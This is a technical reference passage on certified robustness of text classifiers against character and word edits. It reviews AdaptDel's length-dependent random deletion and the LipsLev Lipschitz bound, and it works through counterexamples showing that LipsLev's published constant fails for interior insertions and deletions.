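With a fixed rate, r substitutions are always the worst case, which gives a formula for the radius. With a variable rate, Huang and colleagues also check other combinations of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Their algorithm estimates the scores of the top two classes once, from copies of x. It then tries radii of 1, 2, 3 and so on, checking every combination of edits that adds up to the radius. It stops when the lower bound for the predicted class no longer exceeds the upper bound for the runner-up.

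This is computationally feasible because the deletion rate depends only on length. The counts of each edit type determine the length of x′, and therefore its deletion rate. They also determine how many elements the attacker leaves unchanged, which form a common subsequence of x and x′. All altered texts with the same counts therefore share one bound, whatever words the attacker chose. There are (r + 1)(r + 2)/2 combinations of counts at radius r, for a total of 7,770 up to radius 34.

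If the rate also depended on content, two texts with the same counts could have different rates. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm for this case. It too samples only from x, but it must compute a bound for every text in the ball. For a 38-word news item and two edits, that means at least 5.6 trillion bounds instead of ten.

As printed, the length-based algorithm returns the first radius that fails instead of the last one that passes. The published results don't seem to contain this error. In one configuration the mean radius on IMDB is 0.34, but the printed version would give nearly every correctly classified text a radius of at least 1.

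### The length rule

AdaptDel sets the rate to

ψ = max(p_lb, p(1 − k/length)).

The floor p_lb is the lowest deletion rate allowed, p is the rate that very long inputs approach, and k controls how quickly the rate rises. In the experiments, p is 1, and k is the number of words that a text of average length would keep, on average, at the floor rate. For example, if the floor is 0.9 and texts average 200 words, k is 20. The rate is then 0.90 at 200 words and 0.98 at 1,000.

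| Length in words | Words kept at a fixed 90% | Ceiling at a fixed 90% | AdaptDel rate | Words kept by AdaptDel | Fixed-rate ceiling at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 6 | 90% | 5 | 6 |
| 200 | 20 | 6 | 90% | 20 | 6 |
| 500 | 50 | 6 | 96% | 20 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 6 | 98% | 20 | 34 |

The ceilings in the last column come from Huang and colleagues' fixed-rate formula in *RS-Del*. They are only a guide, because the adaptive bound must also allow for edits that change the rate. The adaptive radius can't exceed the fixed-rate radius for the same votes and rate, because substitutions alone impose that limit. Other mixtures of edits may reduce it further.

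With p = 1, every text longer than average keeps about k words. A few insertions or deletions then barely change the lengths of the copies, which is why the changing rate made so little difference in the example above. The ceiling also becomes a roughly constant share of the text, about 3.5% when k is 20.

For texts shorter than average, however, the deletion rate stays at the floor, as with fixed-rate deletion. Without the floor, a 40-word text would have a rate of 50%, too low to certify even one edit, and a text of 20 words or fewer would lose no words. Huang and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy on short texts to avoid radii of zero. The headline in their slides has a rate of 60%, so it requires a lower floor than the 90% in their main experiments.

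### Calibrating the rate by length group

AdaptDel+ replaces the single k with a separate value for each length group. It uses 17 groups for Yelp, 16 for IMDB, 4 for SpamAssassin and 6 for LUN. The SpamAssassin groups are split at 137, 230 and 324 words.

For each group, Huang and colleagues sample training texts, 50 for SpamAssassin and 200 for the others. They look for the k that gives the largest radius at which certified accuracy is still at least 75%, or 40% for Yelp. If two values of k give the same radius, they choose the one with the higher certified accuracy. They use golden-section search, which compares two values inside a range, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats. This works if the results improve up to some k and then decline, which Huang and colleagues say is approximately true.

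Huang and colleagues train the base classifier before they know the best deletion rates, so they use copies of the inputs with random deletion rates between 70% and 99%. They don't retrain the classifier after calibration.

The search is noisy because each comparison uses few texts and only 256 copies per text for certification. The resulting k doesn't always increase with length. The printed procedure also skips the shortest group, leaving its k at zero. That would delete every word, so the experiments presumably set this value some other way.

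Boundaries between groups can also reduce the radius. Suppose k were 10 just below the boundary at 230 words and 15 above it. Inserting one word into a 229-word email would then make its copies half again as long on average. With μ = 0.95, the guaranteed score would fall to 0.52, and the certified radius would be 1, compared with 13 from the fixed-rate formula at the email's own deletion rate. The certificate remains sound because the algorithm looks up the rate for each altered length, but texts near a boundary may lose most of their radius. AdaptDel's smooth rule avoids such jumps.

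### Results on four datasets

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with RoBERTa on three datasets from *CERT-ED* and on Yelp reviews, which the classifier sorts into five levels of satisfaction. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by the mean certified radius in words, where misclassified texts count as zero.

| Dataset | No smoothing | Fixed rate, 90% | AdaptDel, floor 90% | AdaptDel, floor 95% | AdaptDel+ |
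|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 48.4%, 1.41 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 85.3%, 4.26 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 97.7%, 11.58 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 96.2%, 9.64 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

(The paper's main table labels the IMDB results "SpamAssassin" and the SpamAssassin results "Yelp". Its table of different floors has the right labels.)

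According to the paper, the two methods raise the mean radius by over 50% on average. Compared with fixed-rate deletion at 90%, the gain averages 23% for AdaptDel and 71% for AdaptDel+. Nearly all of AdaptDel+'s gain comes from SpamAssassin and LUN, where the radius more than doubles. On Yelp, the radius rises by only 3%.

Part of the gain comes from deleting more words, not from adapting the rate to length. *CERT-ED* already reported a median radius of 10 words on both SpamAssassin and LUN with a fixed rate of 95%. AdaptDel+ has somewhat larger radii on these datasets but lower accuracy. A fairer test of adaptation would compare methods at equal clean accuracy. The 90% columns for the fixed rate and AdaptDel come close to this on every dataset except Yelp. On those other datasets, AdaptDel's radius is 14% to 24% larger than the fixed rate's, and its accuracy is at most 0.3 points lower.

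The calibration in AdaptDel+ also offers little improvement over AdaptDel with a higher floor. On SpamAssassin and LUN, AdaptDel with a 95% floor is about one point more accurate than AdaptDel+, and its mean radius is about one word smaller. The calibration search does not account for clean accuracy as long as certified accuracy stays above the threshold. On LUN, the share of misclassified articles rises from 1.8% with the fixed rate to 4.9% with AdaptDel+.

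### Gains by length

Huang and colleagues also divide each test set into four equal groups by length. On Yelp, the methods perform similarly in the two shorter groups, but both adaptive methods do much better than the others in the longest. On IMDB, too, the gain is clear only among the longest reviews. This fits the length rule, which leaves the deletion rate unchanged for texts shorter than average. On SpamAssassin, AdaptDel+ has the strongest certificates in every group. On LUN, it does worse than the other methods on the shortest articles, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its unstable search.

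They also measure how closely the distribution of radii matches that of text lengths, after putting both on the same scale. On SpamAssassin, the gap narrows from 0.57 with a fixed rate to 0.30 with AdaptDel and 0.14 with AdaptDel+. But comparing the two distributions doesn't show whether longer texts have larger radii, so the results by length group are better evidence.

### How five words become 30 orders of magnitude

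The paper's abstract reports that the number of texts a median certificate covers increases by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Only AdaptDel+ achieves gains of this size, and only on two datasets. Compared with fixed-rate deletion, it raises the median from 10^38.7 to 10^72.7 texts on SpamAssassin and from 10^37.7 to 10^66.9 on LUN, but lowers it slightly on IMDB, from 10^14.5 to 10^14.0. With the 90% floor, AdaptDel's largest gain is from 10^37.7 to 10^38.9, on LUN.

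As with the counts in *CERT-ED*, a small difference in radius makes a very large difference in the count. In a 200-word text with around ten edits, each further edit multiplies the count by roughly one million, so five more multiply it by 10^30. The gains on SpamAssassin and LUN therefore amount to a radius five or six words larger.

### Computing cost and attacks

Adaptive deletion usually makes certification faster, because the copies of long texts are shorter. Checking the combinations of edits takes less than 5% of the total time.

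| Seconds per certified text | Masking, 90% | Fixed rate, 90% | AdaptDel, floor 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| IMDB | 13.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| SpamAssassin | 13.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| LUN | 14.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Huang and colleagues found AdaptDel 20% faster than fixed-rate deletion in a separate benchmark on SpamAssassin, but slower on the full test set. AdaptDel+ also needs a one-time calibration for each dataset, which takes 8 to 12 hours on an A100 graphics card.

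AdaptDel's larger certificates did not make the classifier noticeably harder to attack than fixed-rate deletion did. Huang and colleagues ran five attacks on 200 texts each from IMDB, LUN and SpamAssassin, with at most 3,000 queries and two hours per text. Under TextFooler on IMDB, for example, AdaptDel classified 48.5% of the reviews correctly, compared with 53.0% for the fixed rate, but a difference of this size can easily arise by chance in a sample of 200.

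They also tested FreeLB, which trains a model on adversarially altered inputs and provides no certificate. Its accuracy on IMDB fell to 6% under BERT-Attack, compared with 57.5% for AdaptDel. Under Clare, however, FreeLB was more accurate, at 73.5% compared with 66.5% for AdaptDel.

### Later work

Huang and colleagues suggest large language models as an application because their inputs vary so much in length, but they tested only RoBERTa. The certificates others have since proposed for language models use different kinds of noise. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with similar ones. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers joint changes to text and a second input, and corrupts each token of a text suffix with the same fixed probability.

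Zargarbashi and colleagues build on deletion, but with the single deletion rate used in *CERT-ED*. They apply their marginal test, which takes less computation than the full certificate, to AG-News and state the guarantee for insertions. At a radius of 1, the full certificate covers 89.3% of the news items and the marginal test covers 70.7%. At a radius of 3, they cover 61.8% and 23.9%, respectively.

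Their insertion bound is actually the bound for an attacker who deletes words. Under this bound, r insertions can multiply a class's score by at most 1/p_del^r, so a score of zero would have to stay at zero. But if the base classifier outputs "sports" only when a copy contains a particular word missing from the original input, inserting that word raises the score for "sports" from zero to 1 − p_del. The *RS-Del* table has the same reversed labels. The results on AG-News therefore support a guarantee against deletions, not insertions.

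Huang and colleagues tested length-dependent deletion only on text, but it could be more useful for executables, whose sizes vary far more. At 99.5% deletion, a typical 250 KB program in Sleipnir2 keeps about 1,250 bytes, and its certified radius can't exceed 138. If a 2 MB program also kept 1,250 bytes, the limit would be about 1,100. The present algorithm would then have to check over 200 million combinations of edits for a single file, so the method would need a faster way to find the worst combination.

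## Lipschitz bounds for character-level convolutional networks

LipsLev, the Lipschitz method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, needs only one run of the classifier, unlike random deletion. It measures edit distance in characters. It derives its bound from the network's weights, so it applies only to one type of convolutional network.

In their conference slides, Abad Rocamora and colleagues show four news items that the language model BERT classifies correctly until one character changes. Inserting a backslash into the word "tweet" changes BERT's label for an item about Tesla's share price from "business" (97%) to "science and technology" (98%). Abad Rocamora's doctoral thesis, summarised in EPFL's *PhD Defense of Elias Abad Rocamorra* (2026), shows that character-level attacks can also get past spelling correctors, which were long thought to be a sufficient defence.

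The published LipsLev bound is correct for substitutions, but its proof contains an error for insertions and deletions inside a text. One can build small networks for which the certified radius is wrong.

### From characters to class scores

The network computes its scores in five steps:

1. It represents each character c as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that character and 0 everywhere else. A learned matrix E then turns this into a vector of real numbers e_c, the character's embedding.
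2. A convolution slides a window of q positions along the text. The kernel has one matrix K_j for each position j in the window. It multiplies the j-th vector in the window by K_j and adds up the results. Zero vectors pad the text at both ends, so a text of m characters has m + q − 1 windows.
3. A ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat several times.
4. The network adds up the outputs of all the windows. This gives a single vector of fixed size, however long the text is.
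5. The score of class y is the dot product of this sum with a weight vector w_y.

Take an alphabet of two letters with embeddings a = +1 and b = −1, and a single filter of width 2 with weights 1 and −1. On "abab", the five windows give −1, 2, −2, 2 and −1. After the ReLU, the sum is 4. The filter outputs 2 wherever "ab" occurs, so the sum is twice the number of occurrences.

The theorem requires convolutions without an additive constant, so that a window of zeros gives an output of zero.

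### ERP distance

After the first step, the text is a sequence of real vectors. Levenshtein distance treats any two different vectors as equally far apart, so it can't show whether a layer has moved them closer together or further apart. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use edit distance with real penalty (ERP distance), which Chen and Ng introduced in 2004.

An alignment of two sequences of vectors pairs some vectors of the first with vectors of the second, in order, and leaves the rest unpaired. Each pair adds the norm of the difference between its two vectors to the alignment's total, and each unpaired vector adds its own norm, as if it were paired with a zero vector. The ERP distance is the smallest total over all alignments. For example, (3, 5) and (3, 1, 5) are at distance 1, because the 3s and 5s match and the 1 stays unpaired.

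The recursive definition resembles the one for Levenshtein distance. If one sequence is empty, the distance is the sum of the norms in the other. Otherwise, with a₁ and b₁ as the first vectors, it is the smallest of

- ‖a₁‖ plus the distance left after removing a₁,
- ‖b₁‖ plus the distance left after removing b₁, and
- ‖a₁ − b₁‖ plus the distance left after removing both.

ERP distance between sequences of one-hot vectors equals Levenshtein distance if it uses the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry. Each unpaired character then adds 1 to the distance, as an insertion or deletion does. The vectors of two different characters differ by 1 in one entry and −1 in another, so a substitution also adds 1. Pairs of identical characters add nothing. With the Euclidean norm, a substitution would add about 1.41.

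### The published constant, layer by layer

Suppose two texts are k edits apart. The proof follows the distance between them through the network.

The embedding layer replaces each character c with a vector e_c. Under the alignment that gives the Levenshtein distance k, each unpaired character adds at most the largest ‖e_c‖ in the alphabet to the total, and each substitution adds at most the largest ‖e_c − e_d‖. If M(E) is the larger of these two values, the embedded texts are at most M(E) · k apart in ERP distance.

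**Convolution.** According to Lemma S9 of the paper, a convolution multiplies ERP distance by at most

M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + ‖K₂‖ + … + ‖K_q‖,

where ‖K_j‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix K_j can stretch a vector.

**ReLU.** Replacing negative numbers with zero never makes a vector longer or moves two vectors further apart, so the ERP distance cannot grow.

**Sum over positions.** The sums for the two texts differ by at most the ERP distance between the two sequences. For any alignment, the difference between the sums equals the differences within pairs plus the unpaired vectors, with a minus sign for those from the second sequence. Its norm is therefore at most the sum of the norms of these terms, and the ERP distance is the smallest such sum over all alignments.

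**Output.** The margin of class y over a rival ŷ is the dot product of w_y − w_ŷ with the summed vector. If the sum changes by some amount, the margin changes by at most ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ times that amount. (This factor uses the dual norm, which is the sum of absolute values if the other layers use the maximum norm.)

Multiplying these factors gives the theorem:

change in margin ≤ ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ · ∏M(K) · M(E) · k

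The product has one factor M(K) for each convolutional layer. Dividing the margin by this constant gives the certified radius:

R = floor( margin / (‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ · ∏M(K) · M(E)) )

With one convolutional layer and factors of 0.5, 3 and 1.2, the constant is 1.8, so a margin of 5 certifies two edits.

The bound has the same form for the 1-norm, the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues report results for all three.

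The embedding factor can be smaller if it is computed separately for each text. M(E) covers replacing any character with any other, but an attacker can replace only characters that are in the text, so a local constant need only compare those characters with the rest of the alphabet. If "#" and "@" have the two embeddings furthest apart and the text contains neither, the local constant may be smaller and the radius larger. The local constant must still include the norms of all the embeddings, because the attacker can insert any character.

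### Training with each layer divided by its constant

LipsLev keeps the constant small during training by dividing each layer's output by that layer's constant, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. The output layer can be divided by the largest ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ over all pairs of classes. According to the theorem, one edit can then change any margin by at most 1, so the radius is at least the margin rounded down.

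Dividing the layers after training would not change the certified radius. Without bias terms, the division scales all the scores by the same factor, so the margins and the Lipschitz constant shrink in proportion. Dividing the layers during training matters because the training objective depends on the absolute size of the margins. The network can no longer enlarge the margins by scaling up its weights, so it has to learn features that separate the classes by more per edit.

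The slides list tokenizers, self-attention and larger models as open problems, so the method does not yet cover modern language models. Tokenizers are difficult because one inserted character can change how a whole word splits into tokens.

### One alignment for every kernel position

The error is in the convolution step. To bound the ERP distance between the outputs for two texts, the proof splits the cost of an alignment into one part for each kernel position. Each position is applied to the whole text, one character per window. If position j could have its own alignment, the minimum cost would be at most ‖K_j‖ times the ERP distance between the inputs. The proof minimizes separately for each position and adds the results to get M(K).

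But an alignment pairs whole windows, so all the kernel positions have to use the same alignment. The proof works only if the minimum of the sum is no larger than the sum of the separate minima, and it can be larger.

The same alignment is best for every kernel position after a substitution, but not after an insertion, because each position reads the inserted character in a different window. If the alignment leaves out the window where the first position reads it, the first position is aligned in all later windows. The last position reads the inserted character q − 1 windows earlier, so it is misaligned from that window until the omitted one.

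The following counterexample is this reference's own calculation, not a published result. The embeddings are again a = +1 and b = −1. The only filter has width 7 and weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1), so it subtracts the seventh value in the window from the first. The output weights of the two classes differ by 1. Inserting an "a" in the middle of "abababababab" gives "abababaababab".

| Windows | Outputs for the original text | Outputs after the insertion |
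|---|---|---|
| First six, which begin in the padding | −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| Those entirely inside the text | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2 |
| Last six, which end in the padding | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Sum after the ReLU | 6 | 12 |

In the original text, letters six places apart are always the same, so the middle windows give zero. The extra "a" breaks this pattern, and most windows that span it begin and end with different letters. The margin changes by 6, but the theorem allows a change of at most 4, since M(K) and M(E) are both 2 and the published constant is therefore 1 · 2 · 2 = 4. Padding does not cause the discrepancy, because the windows that reach into it give the same outputs before and after the insertion.

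The ERP distances confirm that the error is in the convolution step. The embedded texts are at distance 1, the norm of the inserted "a", so by Lemma S9 the convolution outputs should be at most 2 apart. The actual distance is 12. One alignment reaches this total by leaving the last of the seven middle windows unpaired, which adds 2, and pairing each of the other five nonzero values with a zero, which adds 2 each time. No alignment can have a smaller total, because the absolute values of the outputs sum to 12 before the insertion and 24 after it.

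With separate alignments, the first and last kernel positions would each contribute 1, which gives the 2 in the lemma. With the shared alignment, the first position still contributes 1, but the last contributes 11.

### A certificate that one insertion breaks

In the example above, the margin changes by more than the theorem allows, but the predicted class stays the same. A second example, also calculated for this reference, shows that the radius formula can certify a prediction even though a single insertion changes it. This example uses narrower windows of five characters, one-hot embeddings for "a" and "b", and the maximum norm.

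The network has two filters. The first outputs 1 for each window that begins with "a" and does not end with "b", and zero or less for every other window. The second outputs 1 for each window that ends with "b", so its sum is the number of b's in the text. The score for class 1 is a quarter of the second filter's sum, and the score for class 2 is the first filter's sum.

The text "ababbababbbbbbb" contains eleven b's, so class 1 scores 2.75. Every "a" has a "b" four places later, so class 2 scores zero and the margin is 2.75. The Lipschitz constant is 2.5, the product of 1.25 for the output weights, 2 for the kernel and 1 for the embeddings. Dividing the margin by this constant gives 1.1, so the certified radius is 1.

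Inserting an "a" after the fourth letter gives "abababababbbbbbb". The number of b's has not changed, but three of the a's now have another "a" four places later. Class 2 scores 3 and wins by 0.25, so the attacker has changed the prediction with one edit, which is inside the certified radius.

The constant also fails for deletions, because deleting the new letter changes the margin by the same 3 points in the other direction, more than the 2.5 the constant allows.

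### Why a larger factor cannot save the lemma

Replacing M(K) with a larger number does not fix Lemma S9, because ERP distance ignores zero vectors. The sequences (1, −1) and (1, 0, −1) are at distance 0, since an unpaired zero adds nothing to the distance. A filter of width 2 with both weights equal to 1 turns them into (1, 0, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which are at distance 2, so no finite multiple of the input distance bounds the output distance.

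Zero vectors are also common inside these networks, because the ReLU can set every number in a window's output to zero. In a deeper network, two sequences that differ only in their zero vectors would have an ERP distance of zero, although the next convolution could produce different outputs for them. A repair therefore has to count edits to the text itself.

### Edits that the published constant does cover

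Substitutions do not shift any characters. Pair each window of the original text with the window at the same place in the altered text, and every kernel position is in step. Each kernel position reads the substituted character exactly once. If the attacker replaces c with d, the outputs therefore change by at most

(‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖) · ‖e_c − e_d‖ ≤ M(K) · M(E).

The same pairing works in every later layer, so the published constant is valid for substitutions at any depth. A LipsLev radius of 3 is a deterministic certificate in Hamming distance that no three substitutions can change the prediction.

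The constant also covers characters added or removed at either end of the text. Adding a character at the end replaces one zero vector of the padding with an embedding, which acts like a substitution. Adding one at the beginning also shifts the whole text by one place, but the sum over windows does not depend on where the text starts.

The unproven cases are therefore insertions and deletions in the interior. Two of the four attacks in the slides, the backslash in "tweet" and the "2" in "E2lections", are of this kind.

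### A constant for insertions and deletions

The following repair is also this reference's own derivation. Suppose a network has one convolutional layer and the attacker inserts one character. The altered text has one more window than the original, so one window must stay unpaired. We choose a kernel position u and leave unpaired the window that has the inserted character at position u.

Position u now reads the same character in both windows of every pair. Any other position j is out of step in |j − u| pairs, where it compares a character with its neighbour. Each of these comparisons adds at most ‖K_j‖ · M(E) to the cost. The unpaired window adds at most another ‖K_j‖ · M(E) for each position, including u. Position j therefore contributes at most (1 + |j − u|) · ‖K_j‖ · M(E). This holds for every u, so the proof can use the best one:

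M′(K) = min over u of Σ_j (1 + |j − u|) · ‖K_j‖

A deletion reverses an insertion and has the same bound. A substitution changes the outputs by at most M(K) · M(E), and M(K) is never larger than M′(K). An attacker who makes k edits can make them one at a time, so the total change in the margin is at most

‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ · M′(K) · M(E) · k.

In the width-7 example, M′(K) is 8 and the repaired bound allows a change of 16, while the actual change is 6. In the example with the false certificate, M′(K) is 6 and the whole constant is 7.5, so the margin of 2.75 correctly gives a radius of zero. The repaired bound is well above the actual change in both cases, and a more careful proof might lower it.

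The ratio M′(K)/M(K) depends on how the kernel's weight is distributed across the window. It equals 1 if only one position has any weight, and it is largest when half of the weight is at each end.

| Window width | M′(K) / M(K) with equal norms | M′(K) / M(K) with half the weight at each end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

A defender can use the smaller constant for substitutions and apply the larger one only to insertions and deletions. Suppose a substitution can change the margin by at most 1 and an insertion or deletion by at most 2.2. A margin of 5 then rules out attacks with four substitutions, with two insertions, or with one insertion and two substitutions. The certified Levenshtein radius is 2, because it must hold for any mix of edit types.

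The local version of M(E) remains valid for a single edit because every comparison involves at least one character of the original text. With two or more edits, an inserted character may be compared with another inserted character, so the proof needs the constant for the whole alphabet.

The repair extends to deeper networks if all the convolutional layers are treated as a single wide window. With two layers of width 5, each final output depends on nine characters. The bound on each position's influence is the sum, over all paths from that position to the output, of the product of the norms along the path. With equal norms in both layers, the nine bounds are in the ratio 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Substituting these bounds for the ‖K_j‖ in the formula for M′ gives a constant 2.6 times the published one.

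Training could also use the repaired constant as the divisor. This would favour kernels whose weight is concentrated around one position, since the constant penalises weight far from u. How accurate such networks would be is an open question.

### What happens to the reported radii

Abad Rocamora and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2025. Its entry in the proceedings shows no erratum, and later publications repeat the claim. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes LipsLev as bounding each layer's Lipschitz constant in an extension of Levenshtein distance. The example with the inserted zero rules out such a bound for ERP distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* restates the theorem and the radius without reservation. The summary of Abad Rocamora's thesis, defended in March 2026, says that LipsLev can handle insertions and deletions.

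The published proof does not establish the reported radii against these two kinds of edit, but this does not show that an attacker can change any of the reported predictions. The counterexamples use hand-picked weights and strictly patterned texts, and a trained network's margin may never change nearly as much on ordinary English. The paper's certified accuracies can still be read as results for substitutions.

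For one edit, the exhaustive check on AG-News could show whether the certificates are correct for the items it covered. This would require comparing the two sets of results item by item, because the totals alone cannot rule out that a few certified items were vulnerable. No exhaustive check was completed for two edits, so those certificates depend on the proof.

For a network with one convolutional layer, the check can be faster than running the whole network on every variant. With windows of width q, an interior insertion removes at most q − 1 windows, adds at most q, and leaves the rest unchanged. For a text of 240 characters and windows of width 5, a program would have to compute at most five new windows per variant instead of about 245.

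Recomputing the radii with the repaired constant would take even less work, since it needs only the margins and the norms of the trained kernels. According to C4DT's *LipsLev*, a software listing by EPFL's Center for Digital Trust, the released code includes pre-trained models, so no new training should be necessary. The radii could change substantially. For example, if a network has a published constant of 1 and equal kernel norms at width 5, a text with a margin of 1.5 keeps its certificate against one substitution but loses it against one interior insertion, which requires a margin above 2.2.

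## Randomized and deterministic certificates compared

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested LipsLev on four collections of English texts and compared it with random deletion. All of LipsLev's published radii depend on the disputed convolution step, so they are proven for substitutions but not for insertions and deletions inside a text.

### LipsLev on four datasets

The datasets include AG-News, IMDB, SST-2, which contains single sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and Fake-News, which contains articles labelled reliable or unreliable. Each network had one convolutional layer with 100 filters, each spanning 5 characters on SST-2 and 10 on the other datasets. The networks converted capitals to lowercase, so changing "free" to "FREE" did not affect their output.

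Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained three networks for each dataset and norm and averaged the results. The table shows the norm with the highest LipsLev result at one edit. The last four columns give certified accuracy.

| Dataset | Norm | Clean accuracy | Exhaustive check, 1 edit | Interval bounds, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | Euclidean | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
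| SST-2 | 1-norm | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | maximum | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News | 1-norm | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

The exhaustive results are higher than LipsLev's in all twelve combinations of dataset and norm. There is no exhaustive result at two edits, but the attack Charmer gives an upper limit on the true robustness. On AG-News, the model still classified 46.47% of the texts correctly under Charmer, so the true figure could be more than three times what LipsLev certified. On Fake-News, the limit is 79.33%, only four points above what LipsLev certified.

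The Fake-News row covers just 50 articles, because the exhaustive check took about 16 minutes for each. LipsLev is fast enough for a larger sample, and on 1,000 articles the same type of network had a clean accuracy of 95.9% and these results:

| Edits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 88.9% | 76.0% | 56.3% | 38.5% | 24.1% | 15.8% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 4.3% |

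LipsLev's median certified radius is therefore 3 characters on Fake-News. It is zero on the other three datasets, because LipsLev certifies fewer than half of their texts against a single edit.

Longer texts are easier to certify. On AG-News, the texts that LipsLev certified averaged 259 characters and the others 228. On SST-2, the averages were 127 and 98. The exhaustive check shows the same tendency. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The network's design probably contributes too, because it adds up the outputs of all the windows, so a long text can have a larger margin while the Lipschitz constant stays the same.

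### Exhaustive checking and interval bounds

The exhaustive check took 2 to 4 seconds per text on SST-2, 15 to 29 seconds on AG-News and 2 to 4 minutes on IMDB. Checking every variant at two edits is impractical, because a text with 30,000 variants at one edit has roughly 450 million at two. A check that takes 29 seconds at one edit would take about five days at two.

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network with a range. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, then 2x − 3y lies between −1 and 4, and a ReLU turns this into a range from 0 to 4. Applying such rules layer by layer gives a range for the margin, and the prediction is safe if the whole range is positive. For images, a single pass covers every allowed change to the pixels.

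This doesn't carry over to text, even for substitutions, which keep the length fixed. An attacker can put any character at any position, so the range at each position has to cover the whole alphabet. The ranges together then include every text of that length, and nothing can be certified.

Po-Sen Huang and colleagues (a different Huang from the first author of *RS-Del*) avoided this problem in 2019. They ran every variant of the text through the convolution and the sum over positions, then recorded the lowest and highest value of each filter's sum, so the ranges only had to pass through the output layer. They allowed only substitutions by neighbouring keys on an English keyboard, which gave at most 722 variants of an AG-News item, and they could widen the ranges for one edit to cover several edits.

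Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended the method to insertions and deletions, where the stretching no longer works and an item can have over a hundred times as many variants. Interval bounds then take as much computation as the exhaustive check and certify less. Suppose the margin is the first filter's sum minus the second's, and the sums are 5 and 3. One edit can change them to 4 and 2 or to 6 and 4, so the margin stays at 2. But the ranges 4 to 6 and 2 to 4 also allow both sums to be 4, which no edit produces. The margin would then be zero, so interval bounds can't certify the text.

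Interval bounds still certified more texts than LipsLev in six of the twelve combinations, including all those on SST-2 and IMDB. The two methods tied on Fake-News, and LipsLev did better on AG-News. The comparison favours LipsLev because all the networks were trained for it. Training them for interval bounds would have required tens of thousands of variants per text.

LipsLev's clear advantage is speed, at 0.8 to 17 milliseconds per text. According to the paper, it is four to seven orders of magnitude faster than the other two methods, but the paper's own timings give a factor of about 900 to 165,000, or three to five orders of magnitude.

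For a single edit to a short text, the exhaustive check is the better certificate if a half-minute wait is acceptable, because it is exact and does not rely on the disputed step.

### The accuracy that the constraint costs

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared three ways of training on SST-2: without constraints, with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, and with each layer divided by its own Lipschitz constant. The comparison used the Euclidean norm and 1,000 sentences set aside from the training data.

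| Training | Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1 edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 129.1 | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Penalty of 0.001 | 37.7 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 8.8 | 81.6% | 0.1% |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% |
| Each layer divided by its constant | 1.0 | 66.6% | 7.2% |

Dividing the layers lowers clean accuracy by 20.6 points, and LipsLev then certifies only 7.2% of the sentences. With a constant of 129, even a robust prediction would almost never have a large enough margin to be certified, so the zero for standard training doesn't show that the network is fragile. An exhaustive check would measure the standard network's robustness in only a few seconds per sentence, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues report exhaustive results only for networks trained with the constraint.

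The Lipschitz constraint allows much larger margins than the networks reach. If one edit changes the margin by at most 1, a text of 240 characters could in principle have a margin of up to 240, because deleting every character takes 240 edits and leaves an empty text, which scores zero for every class. Yet on AG-News, where texts are about that long, only 39% are correctly classified with a margin of about 1 or more.

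The network trained with the strongest penalty gives nearly the same answer for every sentence, so its results in the table look better than they are. With the maximum norm, the same penalty produced a certified accuracy of 55.7%, exactly what always choosing the more common label would give. In any task with two classes, that strategy has a certified accuracy of at least 50% at every radius. LipsLev's certified accuracy on SST-2 and IMDB is lower than that even at one edit. Certified accuracy can therefore rank two methods only if their clean accuracy is similar.

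Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with one to four convolutional layers on AG-News and SST-2, and both clean and certified accuracy fell as they added layers. The decline was smallest with the Euclidean norm. They suspect that gradients shrink as they pass back through the constrained layers, a known problem in image networks, and they leave the problem open.

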